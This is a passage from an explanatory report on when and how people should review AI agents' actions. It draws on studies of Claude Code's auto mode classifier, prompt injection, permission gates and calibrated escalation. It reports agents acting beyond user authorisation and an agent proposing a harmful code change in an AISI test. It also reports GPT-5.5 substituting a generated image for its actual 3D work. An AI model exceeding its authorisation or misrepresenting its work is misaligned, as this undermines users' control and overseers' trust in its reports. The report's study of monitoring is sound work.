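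The selection of flagged sessions could even have produced the whole gap. Suppose the two modes had the same total number of sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Auto mode sessions may well attract more flags for minor problems because they tend to run longer. But longer sessions also leave more time for serious harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The comparison is weak evidence that auto mode is safer, and no evidence that it is more dangerous than approval as people ordinarily practise it.

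### Objections to the experiment

The experiment with planted commands is stronger evidence, but Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. A vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against biased counting. The choice of commands may still have happened to suit the classifier, and a different set might have produced a smaller gap.

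The testers were also not working in their own code. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and knows which folders matter. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Working programmers might well catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match auto mode.

The planted command replaced whatever the agent had proposed, so it may have had little to do with the task, which should have made it easier to notice than most real mistakes. Real agents more often do more than the user authorised while working on something useful. In Anthropic's test of an earlier version of auto mode, the classifier missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined,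 the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

Employees had refused some of those 52 actions, so people sometimes catch such mistakes. The sample can't show how often, because it excludes any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

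Anthropic commissioned an outside test of this from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. Willison wants more independent confirmation and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

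### Ambiguous requests and false alarms

Auto mode did far worse when the danger was less obvious. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it independently in spring 2026 with 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request had a clear purpose but could leave the exact targets or the scale of the action uncertain. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel their stale jobs when a colleague's job had a very similar name.

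The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. An LLM judge compared each action with a list of the targets the user had authorised. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
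| Low-risk setting | 59 of 67 (88.1%) | 6 of 65 (9.2%) |
| High-risk setting | 56 of 75 (74.7%) | 16 of 46 (34.8%) |

The classifier did not examine the other 93 actions because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows automatically. It performed poorly even on the actions it did examine. In high-risk settings, such as a queue of live jobs, it caught a slightly larger share of the unauthorised actions, but its false-alarm rate nearly quadrupled.

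Auto mode made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the 128 tasks with no permission checks and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of four tasks.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Still, Anthropic had listed a vague request to cancel a job among the cases auto mode was designed to handle, and in this test auto mode allowed 17 of 32 unauthorised cancellations.

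The classifier's design may explain part of this, because it doesn't see the output of the agent's commands, which could show who owns a job. A programmer might recognise a colleague's job at once, so a human approver could plausibly do better in these cases. However, the test included no human approvers, and a tired one might approve the cancellation anyway.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the state of the code repository and whether it is public. After these changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ from ambiguous requests, so the improvement may not be the same for such requests.

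How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it interrupts. A blocked coding agent can usually try another route, and the user may never notice, but a customer whose refund is blocked has to wait. If a shop's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 2,000 valid refunds a day, eight customers a day would have to wait. At the stress test's rate of 19.8%, almost 400 would. These rates come from coding and may not carry over to refunds, but the difference between them shows why a builder should measure false alarms on the pipeline's own difficult cases as well as on routine ones.

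### Checking effects instead of text

Approval prompts and most automatic checks judge an action mainly by its text. This is a weakness because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that the command uses. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper that judges an action by its effects instead. Caper saves the state of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox without network access and records what changed. A model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

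One of their two tests had 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command destroyed a file. Each was paired with a safe task that had the same request and command. The other, SABER, had 682 tasks with more varied dangers. The table compares auto mode's own classifier with Caper when each ran inside Claude Code.

| | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with hidden damage that ended in harm | 62.7% | 6.9% |
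| Safe twins blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| SABER tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | 10.0% |

Neither the agent nor the classifier in this comparison was an Anthropic model, so the first column describes auto mode's design better than the product customers use. The researchers also created the tasks with hidden damage themselves by extending an earlier test, and these tasks suit a system that observes effects. That system's advantage was much smaller on SABER.

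The results for false alarms may be more useful to a builder. In the version of Caper that ran outside Claude Code, the approving model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it was given only the conversation and the command, but 1.0% when it was also given the recorded effects. When it had to predict the effects, it prevented as much harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so a cautious check needs to include a command's actual effects to avoid blocking a lot of harmless work.

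An action whose effects leave the sandbox, such as paying a refund, can't be tested in a trial run. But the shop can have the pipeline list the payments without making them, and then check the list. This would probably help a human approver too, because "Pay $4,310 to 38 customers, two of whom have already had refunds" is much easier to judge than the command that would make the payments.

### Reviewing high-stakes actions

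Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on, and says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. Its testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were answering a stream of routine prompts. Reviewing one important change, with time to look up what it affects, is a different task, and the August study didn't measure how much that kind of review catches.

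There are also reasons not to leave such changes to a model alone. Li and colleagues report that the best monitor reached an F1 score of only about 65 out of 100 on HackBench, which tests whether models can find the commands that cheat in long records of research work. In July 2026, a human reviewer refused a harmful code change that an AI agent had proposed to a public software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* warns that the margin in several of the agents' attempts was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

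For the shop, careful review might mean that the automatic check handles ordinary refunds and a supervisor examines three unusually large payments a day, each with the order record attached. The supervisor should see these payments even if the check approved them, because reviewing only blocked payments would never catch the bad ones it missed. With three decisions a day, the supervisor has time to telephone a customer or ask the warehouse what came back. The supervisor may still be inattentive, and may lose the skill of spotting problems if real ones are rare, so the shop should occasionally plant an error, such as a payment to the wrong card.

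## Choosing which cases go to a person

People have time to look up each case if they check only a few, so a builder has to choose which cases to send them. The choice depends on how likely a case is to be wrong, how serious an error would be, what a review costs, and how often the reviewer fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a case has a chance q of being wrong, an error costs L and a review costs c. A review saves L if the case is wrong and the reviewer fixes it, which has probability qf. It loses L if the case is right and the reviewer breaks it, which has probability (1 − q)b. Hence:

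expected gain from a review = qfL − (1 − q)bL − c

The gain is positive, and the review pays, when

q > (c/L + b) / (f + b)

Suppose a shop's pipeline handles 10,000 cases and gets 800 wrong. An error costs $100 and a review costs $4. The reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong cases and introduces errors into 1% of the right ones. The threshold for review is (0.04 + 0.01)/(0.60 + 0.01), or about 8.2%. The table compares reviewing everything with reviewing the riskiest 2,000 cases, which contain 560 of the errors. The last column shows the selective review with a much weaker reviewer.

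| | All 10,000 cases | Riskiest 2,000 | Riskiest 2,000, f = 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cases fixed | 480 | 336 | 76 |
| Right cases broken | 92 | 14 | 14 |
| Saved by fixing | $48,000 | $33,600 | $7,616 |
| Lost by breaking | $9,200 | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Cost of reviews | $40,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Net result | −$1,200 | +$24,160 | −$1,824 |

Reviewing every case loses money because the average case has an 8% chance of being wrong, just below the threshold. The average is 28% among the riskiest 2,000 cases and 3% among the other 8,000.

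The weaker reviewer's fix rate is the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment. Stopping a command isn't the same as correcting a reply, so this is only an illustration. That rate raises the threshold to about 34%, and even the riskiest 2,000 cases average less than that. The shop might still gain by sending this reviewer a smaller group of very doubtful cases.

The threshold applies to each case, so a queue can be profitable overall and still include cases that aren't worth reviewing. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a sentiment classifier passed its least confident answers to a second model. The least confident 10% of answers contained 31% of the errors, and the least confident half contained 83%. If the shop's cases followed the same pattern, about 25% of the least confident 1,000 would be wrong, 10% of the next 4,000, and 3% of the rest. The middle group is barely above the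 threshold on average, so many of its cases are probably below it.

Sending more cases to the second model often made the sentiment results worse. Eight of the 18 combinations of dataset and prompt scored best, or tied for best, when the system sent 10% of its answers, compared with four when it sent half. The second model probably changed more correct answers to wrong ones as it received more cases.

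A simpler version of the rule assumes a perfect reviewer, with f at 100% and b at zero. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that the best threshold under that assumption is c/L. In the shop's example, this would be 4%, so the shop would also review cases with a 4% to 8.2% chance of being wrong and lose money on them on average.

Models differ in how readily they escalate decisions to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Neither threshold is wrong in itself, but if a builder lets the model decide when to escalate, swapping one of these models for the other would greatly change the reviewers' workload.

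The researchers also told models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, so they should escalate below 75% accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 64% of the time, or 79% with extended reasoning. After training on worked examples it was almost always right, but the calculation it had learned takes one line of ordinary code, and the difficult part is estimating q. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84%.

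### Errors that a reviewer can fix

The example treats all errors alike, but some are much easier to fix than others. A reviewer can correct a refund amount in seconds by checking the order record, but may spend an hour deciding whether a kettle was faulty when it left the warehouse and still have to guess.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of choosing answers for human review. They built a set of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. One method ranked answers by risk alone, and the other multiplied the risk by how fixable and how serious the error seemed. Almost all the answers sent to the reviewer were wrong under both methods, but the evidence was sufficient to correct about 43 of them under the first and about 102 under the second.

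The second queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed, though, because many of them were hard to fix. In one run it skipped every answer that overstated how far a finding applied. The researchers planted the errors, set the rules for what counted as fixable, and used no human reviewers, so the size of the gain may be different in a real queue.

A builder can get the same benefit by calculating the expected gain from each review with a separate f, L and c for each type of case. If reviewers have limited time, they should start with the cases that have the highest expected gain per minute of review. Some serious errors are worth stopping even if a reviewer can't correct them, so a case with a low fix rate may belong in a queue where the reviewer only approves or refuses.

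### Estimating the chance of error

The easiest way to estimate q is to ask the model how confident it is. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful for ranking cases.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving, and gave a probability for each. Its estimates for the 87 problems in the main analysis averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its success rate was still higher on the 17 problems where it was most confident (four solved, 24%) than on the other 70 (five solved, 7%). With only nine successes, the difference is uncertain, but a mathematician with time for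 a few problems would do well to start with those the model rated most likely to be solved.

This kind of confidence score is good enough for ordering a queue, but the formula should use the error rate in past cases with similar scores. If 500 past replies had a confidence score of 95% and 40 of them were wrong, q for a new reply with that score is 8%.

Models differ a lot in how well calibrated they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both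 scored 0.103, while five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence may not even help rank cases. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six frontier models, confidence on its task was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher for wrong answers. A builder therefore has to check how well confidence tracks correctness on the pipeline's own cases, and check again after changing the model.

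Another signal is how often a model's answers match when the pipeline runs the same question several times. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups free-text answers by meaning before measuring how varied they are. Checking agreement requires several calls per case and misses consistent mistakes. If a model misreads 03/05 as 5 March every time, its answers will all match. Comparing answers from different models helps only if the models make different mistakes.

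A builder with enough past decisions can train a critic, a separate model that predicts whether an output is right. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does this for content moderation and sends a post to a person when the critic's score is too low given the costs involved. A critic can learn that gift-card refunds often go wrong even when the first model is confident. But it learns only from its labels, and it may be unreliable on kinds of requests that were rare or absent in its training data.

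### Confident errors

These signals all fail most seriously when the model is wrong but confident, because the case never reaches a person. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories answered questions whose evidence was buried in other material. Under the original scoring, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence of about 80% or higher. A provisional rescoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, reduced the share to about 50%. Under either scoring, a rule that escalated only answers below 80% confidence would have missed about half of the errors or more.

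The results are better for some tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted the errors that LLM judges made with at least 90% confidence. On one benchmark, the paper's own judge was wrong in 24 of 1,155 such cases (2.1%), and these 24 were about a fifth of all its errors. On a harder benchmark, it was wrong in 9 of 138 (6.5%). The error rate at the same confidence threshold was about three times as high on the harder benchmark, so a threshold that works for routine refunds may be too low for disputed ones.

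Escalating more cases can reduce the number of confident errors, but it takes many reviews. In the worked example, 240 errors remain among the 8,000 cases that nobody reviews, and finding them all would take 8,000 more reviews. A precaution that takes less work is to review a small random sample of those cases. The sample won't catch many errors, but without it the shop couldn't tell whether there were 240 or 2,400.

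### Fixed rules for high stakes

Some cases should go to a person whatever the confidence score. The formula explains why, with one change. So far it has assumed that breaking a right case costs as much as leaving a wrong one. For an approval, that is often untrue: wrongly refusing a good payment usually means a delay, while allowing a bad one may lose the money for good. If a wrong refusal costs M instead of L, a review pays when

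q > (c + bM) / (fL + bM)

Suppose a supervisor checks a $10,000 payment. The review costs $4, and a wrong refusal costs $5 in delay. As before, f is 60% and b is 1%, but f is now the share of bad payments that the supervisor stops. The threshold is about 0.07%, or one payment in 1,500. To show with 95% confidence that a group of payments had an error rate below that, the shop would need about 4,400 past payments with no errors. Few shops have that many large payments, so the sensible rule is to review every large payment.

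If the shop could recover the money by cancelling the payment the next day, L might be $20 instead of $10,000, and the threshold would rise to about 34%. Reversibility therefore matters as much as the size of the payment. A fixed rule can use both, for example by escalating every payment above $500 that the shop can't cancel. But such rules miss harm that comes in small amounts, such as a hundred wrong refunds of $40 each.

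### Guaranteeing an error rate

A builder may want a guarantee that, for example, no more than 5% of the unreviewed cases are wrong. Several statistical methods can provide one. They need a confidence score, which doesn't have to be calibrated, and past cases with known answers.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a fairly simple way to set the confidence threshold. The builder starts with a very high threshold and checks the error rate among the labelled cases above it. Suppose the limit is 5%, and four of the 200 cases above the threshold are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%. That is still below the limit, so the builder tries a lower threshold, which lets more cases through. The builder stops lowering the threshold before the highest plausible error rate exceeds the limit.

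Jung and colleagues tested this on LLM judges that compared two summaries, using 500 labelled examples and aiming for 90% agreement with people. They used several judges, starting with the cheapest, and measured confidence by having a model imitate different human annotators and seeing how often the imitations agreed. The method met its target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and accepted 55.7% of the judgments. When they instead accepted GPT-4's judgment whenever its own confidence was at least 90%, they met the target in only 42% of runs.

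With more labelled examples, a builder can usually escalate fewer cases, because they need to allow less for chance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a simulation in which increasing the labels from 96 to 384 cut the typical share of cases escalated from 32% to 13%. The error rate also fell.

The guarantees depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the old and new ones could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. A sale, a new product or a change in the returns policy could break this condition. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of question types after setting a threshold, and the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials.

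Setting a separate threshold for each topic and difficulty level removed these violations for two of three models on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of the two answered no questions. Separate thresholds would keep the shop's good results on routine refunds from hiding bad results on gift cards, but the shop would need labelled cases for each type of refund.

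*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit total errors from guarantees that limit the error rate among accepted cases. Suppose the shop processes 10,000 cases and accepts 1,000 without review. Limiting expected errors to 5% of all cases allows 500, so half of the accepted cases could be wrong, while limiting them to 5% of accepted cases allows 50. The first limit may suit a shop with a fixed budget for losses, but a customer who receives an unreviewed reply would care about the second.

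Neither limit shows how much work the pipeline will save. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, point out that a system can meet its error guarantee by escalating nearly every case. They calculate how much data is needed to also guarantee that a minimum share of cases is automated. When they tried to make both guarantees for a question-answering system moved to a new kind of text, the method did not certify any threshold, which is useful to know before launch.

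Even a valid guarantee covers only the cases that no person reviews. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) notes that sending a case to a person may not improve the result. A related approach, learning to defer, tries to account for this by training a model on past decisions by both the machine and the person to predict which would do better on a new case. It therefore needs examples of the reviewer's mistakes, which few businesses record.

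### A customer-support system at T-Tech

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that went through most of these steps with real customers. The technology company T-Tech used it to automate work done by its support operators, who read chats, opened procedures, filled in forms and wrote replies. It took about two weeks to partially automate a new procedure.

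T-Tech began by logging what operators did, typically for a week. It then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the operator's next action from the chat and the state of the screen. In tests on past sessions, the trained model picked the right type of action 79% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model the researchers tried with a prompt alone.

The model then began making suggestions. It carried out harmless steps by itself, such as opening a screen, but an operator had to accept or correct each critical action, such as sending a message or closing a chat. Operators accepted 92% of suggested transfers to a colleague, 87% of clicks and 85% of chat closures, but only 51% of messages.

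These decisions became training data for a critic, which scored each critical action the model proposed. If the score was above a threshold, the system acted. Otherwise an operator took over, and the system resumed where the operator left off. T-Tech set the threshold so that operators would have accepted a target share of the approved actions, for example 90%. At first a person checked the end of every session, but later the system could finish some sessions alone.

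In the final stage, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. T-Tech ran three experiments that randomly assigned customers to the new system or an alternative. The table gives the average time operators spent per customer.

| Alternative | Customers per group | Length of test | Time with alternative | Time with automation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone | 15,500 | 7 days | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | 39% |
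| Older chatbot with scripted steps | 77,000 | 32 days | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | 16% |
| Same system, with a person confirming the end of each session | 17,000 | 7 days | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | 20% |

The paper gives the last reduction as 25%, but 37.53 seconds is 20% of the starting time and 25% of the final time.

Evaluators scored the quality of chats from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had handled them, and the scores did not differ significantly between systems in any of the experiments. This is good evidence against a large drop in quality, but weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes, which hardly affect an average.

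The 45% may overstate how many problems the system solved. If a customer didn't reply before a time limit, the session counted as automated, and any later message counted as a new session. The automated sessions were probably also the easier ones. If operators spent no time on the automated 45%, they spent about 253 seconds on each remaining case, longer than the original average. This estimate is rough because T-Tech measured time per customer and automation per session, but a business planning its staffing shouldn't assume the remaining cases will be as quick as before.

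The breakdown of operators' rejections may be the most useful finding for other builders. T-Tech collected 9,370 rejections over four days, and annotators examined a sample from each of seven groups. They estimated that 43.2% of the rejected suggestions were model errors. Another 37.2% were acceptable, but the operator had wanted a softer phrase or an emoji, or had chosen to make an optional check first. In 6.9%, the model lacked something it needed, such as the ability to see a photo or make a phone call. The rest fit no clear category.

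A critic trained on such rejections will learn to escalate some good work, and q will come out too high if every rejection counts as an error. Asking operators to choose between "wrong" and "fine, but I'd put it differently" would help, and Borovkov and colleagues recommend graded labels for this reason. Acceptances may cause the opposite error, because an operator who approves suggestions without reading them trains the critic to treat bad actions as safe.

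The critic was slightly better than the first model's confidence at selecting actions. In an offline test, operators had accepted 74.7% of the actions the critic approved, compared with 70.8% when only confidence was used. T-Tech therefore relied on other safeguards too. It trained a separate model and critic for each type of issue, and left rare types in suggestion mode because they had too few examples. If quality measures for a type got worse, automation stopped for that type until the models had been retrained. Irreversible changes to an account always needed a person's approval. The paper lists sending messages among the actions that need approval, which seems to conflict with its account of sessions that ran from start to finish without an operator.

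### Annotation and grading

Choosing cases for review is also useful when the output is a set of labels. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, studied cancer records at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Researchers need to know whether each change in a patient's drugs began a new line of therapy or continued the old one. GPT-5-mini classified 780 changes across 136 patients and disagreed with clinicians on 56.

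The model's stated confidence was little help in finding those 56, because it was at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of decisions. The errors were concentrated in certain kinds of change. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, often because the record didn't say why the patient had received the transplant.

The researchers therefore estimated q from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions. The method starts with a rough estimate for each kind of change and counts it as four cases. If the rough estimate is 10% and clinicians have overturned 3 of 20 similar decisions, the new estimate is (3 + 4 × 0.10)/(20 + 4), or about 14%. Clinicians review the patients with the most doubtful decisions, and their answers update the estimates before the next round. A shop could use the same method for refunds, tracking each type in a spreadsheet.

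In simulations, this method reduced the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 44.6% of patients. Choosing by the model's stated confidence required reviewing 62.2%, and choosing at random required 81.9%. But the researchers knew when the share reached 5% only because they already had all the answers. A real team would have to rely on the method's own estimate, which typically didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients. By then the true share was 2.1%, so the estimate erred on the safe side. The simulations also assumed that clinicians are always right, which makes f 100% and b zero.

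That assumption can make selective review look much better than it is. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had four older models rate the questions that search engines ask to clarify a query. They sent an item to a person if the models' average confidence was low or their confidence scores differed widely. This cut human labelling by 24% to 45%, depending on the task, and the final labels agreed well with the reference labels.

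However, every item sent to a person was given the reference label. On one task, which used a scale of one to five stars, the models labelled 45% of items and the average error over all items was 0.307 stars. Since the other 55% had no error, the automatic labels must have been off by about 0.68 stars on average. The best single model was off by 0.79 on the whole set. The items left to the models were therefore only slightly easier than average, and most of the improvement came from replacing the other labels with the right answers. Builders should report accuracy for the automatic cases separately, because including the reviewed cases can make a weak selection rule look good.

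People can also answer questions about the rules instead of checking individual cases. In Li, Chu and colleagues' *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a model that graded short answers generated questions for experts about unclear parts of the marking guide. The system gave priority to questions about the answers it graded with the least confidence, and kept a reply only if it led to correct grades on a set of answers already marked by people. The researchers report better grading than earlier methods on six exam questions, although an LLM replaced the experts in answering the lower-priority questions about the guide.

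The review formula undervalues this kind of help because it counts the gain on only one case. If 140 customers return a recalled kettle and the policy doesn't say whether to refund the delivery charge, a supervisor could correct the same mistake 140 times. Answering the question once would cost $4 instead of $560, but a wrong answer would affect all 140 customers, so the question deserves more care than a decision about a single refund.

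## Testing whether the arrangement works

Published results can help a builder choose a sensible design, but fix rates, break rates and catch rates vary so much between models, tasks and reviewers that the builder has to measure them on the pipeline's own cases. The test requires past cases, a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and several arrangements that all correct the same first drafts.

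### Fixing the outcome measure first

A builder should decide what counts as success before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to choose the measure that favours the arrangement they like. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the work against the checklist it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the checklist on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the same work scores zero if success means being accepted as submitted.

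The shop might measure the share of replies it could send unchanged. It should separately count serious errors, such as paying the wrong person, because a few of them would hardly change that share.

A known human result can make a score easier to interpret. When Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a better way to train models, it compared their gains with those from a method that human researchers had published. The agents' best efforts reached 15% of the human gain, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

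If a program does the grading, someone should test it too. It might reject "$96.00" because the recorded answer is "96", and a fault like that could lower every arrangement's score without anyone noticing. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) checked a grading program by giving it the right answers to 1,819 maths problems in six formats, and it accepted them all. A builder should also try wrong answers, since a program that accepted everything would pass that check.

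### Comparing arrangements at equal cost

Every arrangement should start from the same stored first drafts, so that the builder can count how many drafts each arrangement fixed and how many it broke. The table shows invented results for 500 refund requests. Every arrangement below the first row had the same computing budget, enough for about five drafts per request.

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Right afterwards | Human minutes |
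|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 0 | 0 | 440 | 0 |
| Majority vote of five drafts | 14 | 4 | 450 | 0 |
| Self-correction | 18 | 12 | 446 | 0 |
| Human feedback | 33 | 5 | 468 | 500 |
| Self-correction, then human feedback | 36 | 14 | 462 | 500 |

Writing five drafts and taking the most common refund amount would do better than self-correction for the same money, though self-correction still looks worthwhile compared with the first draft alone. The reviewer adds 18 correct replies beyond what this vote achieves, each taking about 28 minutes of work. Running self-correction before the reviewer makes the result worse because it corrects three more replies but makes nine right ones wrong.

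Mirzaei made this kind of comparison with small Qwen models on 150 questions from each of two maths tests. One method, the critique-and-revise loop Self-Refine, called the model seven times per question. Mirzaei counted all the text the loop generated and estimated how accurate a majority vote would be if it used the same amount of text. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model size and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Majority vote at the same cost |
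|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer in five of the six rows, but it scored lower than the vote in all six, and the difference was statistically significant in three. A builder who compared it only with a single answer could miss this shortfall. The scores also don't show whether the loop left nearly every answer alone or broke as many as it fixed, which is another reason to count fixed and broken answers separately.

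None of the seven methods that Mirzaei tested reliably beat the vote, but all the models were small and had no special training in self-correction. *PAG* (2025), which started from the same 1.5B Qwen model and added such training, reports that correcting eight answers once each and then voting beat a plain vote with four times as many samples.

The builder should also log how often each corrector acts. Reflexion, for example, retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong. Mirzaei's smallest model judged every answer right, so it never retried, but the scores did not show this.

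The log should also include the minutes reviewers spend reading replies they leave unchanged, which may be most of their work. METR, which evaluates AI models, shows how to use such a record in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6. A builder could similarly compare how many reviewer minutes two arrangements need to reach the same accuracy.

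Small differences may be due to chance. In the invented test, self-correction fixed 18 drafts and broke 12. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, 30 changes would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time, so the test hasn't shown that self-correction helps. The reviewer's 33 fixes and five breaks would almost never happen by chance. Using the same cases for every arrangement makes a test more sensitive, but with 150 questions Mirzaei still couldn't detect differences smaller than about five or six points. Detecting a one-point gain will probably take several thousand cases.

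### Who should grade

Neither the people who corrected the outputs nor the model that wrote them should grade the test. Grading should also be blind, meaning graders don't know which arrangement produced each output. The tester removes names and comments, gives all the outputs the same formatting and shuffles them. At the end, the tester can ask the graders to guess where each output came from. If they guess much better than chance, the grading wasn't blind.

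At least two people should grade some of the same replies independently. Their raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose each grader passes 90% of replies and they agree on 88%. Two people who passed 90% at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

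A kappa that low often means the grading instructions are unclear. The graders should discuss the replies they disagreed about, rewrite the instructions and grade a new sample.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, as the research institute RAND points out, but LLM judges may disagree with experts in specialised fields. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, for example, human evaluators decide whether AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it on four earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%.

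The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. So an LLM judge may help a builder find the better of two arrangements, but not determine whether either is good enough. The ranking could also be wrong if the arrangements differ less than those models did.

Part of the problem was that a proper check required opening the files in professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of its crude 3D model. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed this. Graders of refund replies likewise need to see the order record as well as the pipeline's account of what it did.

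A reasonable compromise is to have an LLM judge grade every output and people grade a random sample from each arrangement. Comparing the two sets of grades on the sample shows how far off the judge's scores are, and whether the error is the same for each arrangement.

### Biases of LLM judges

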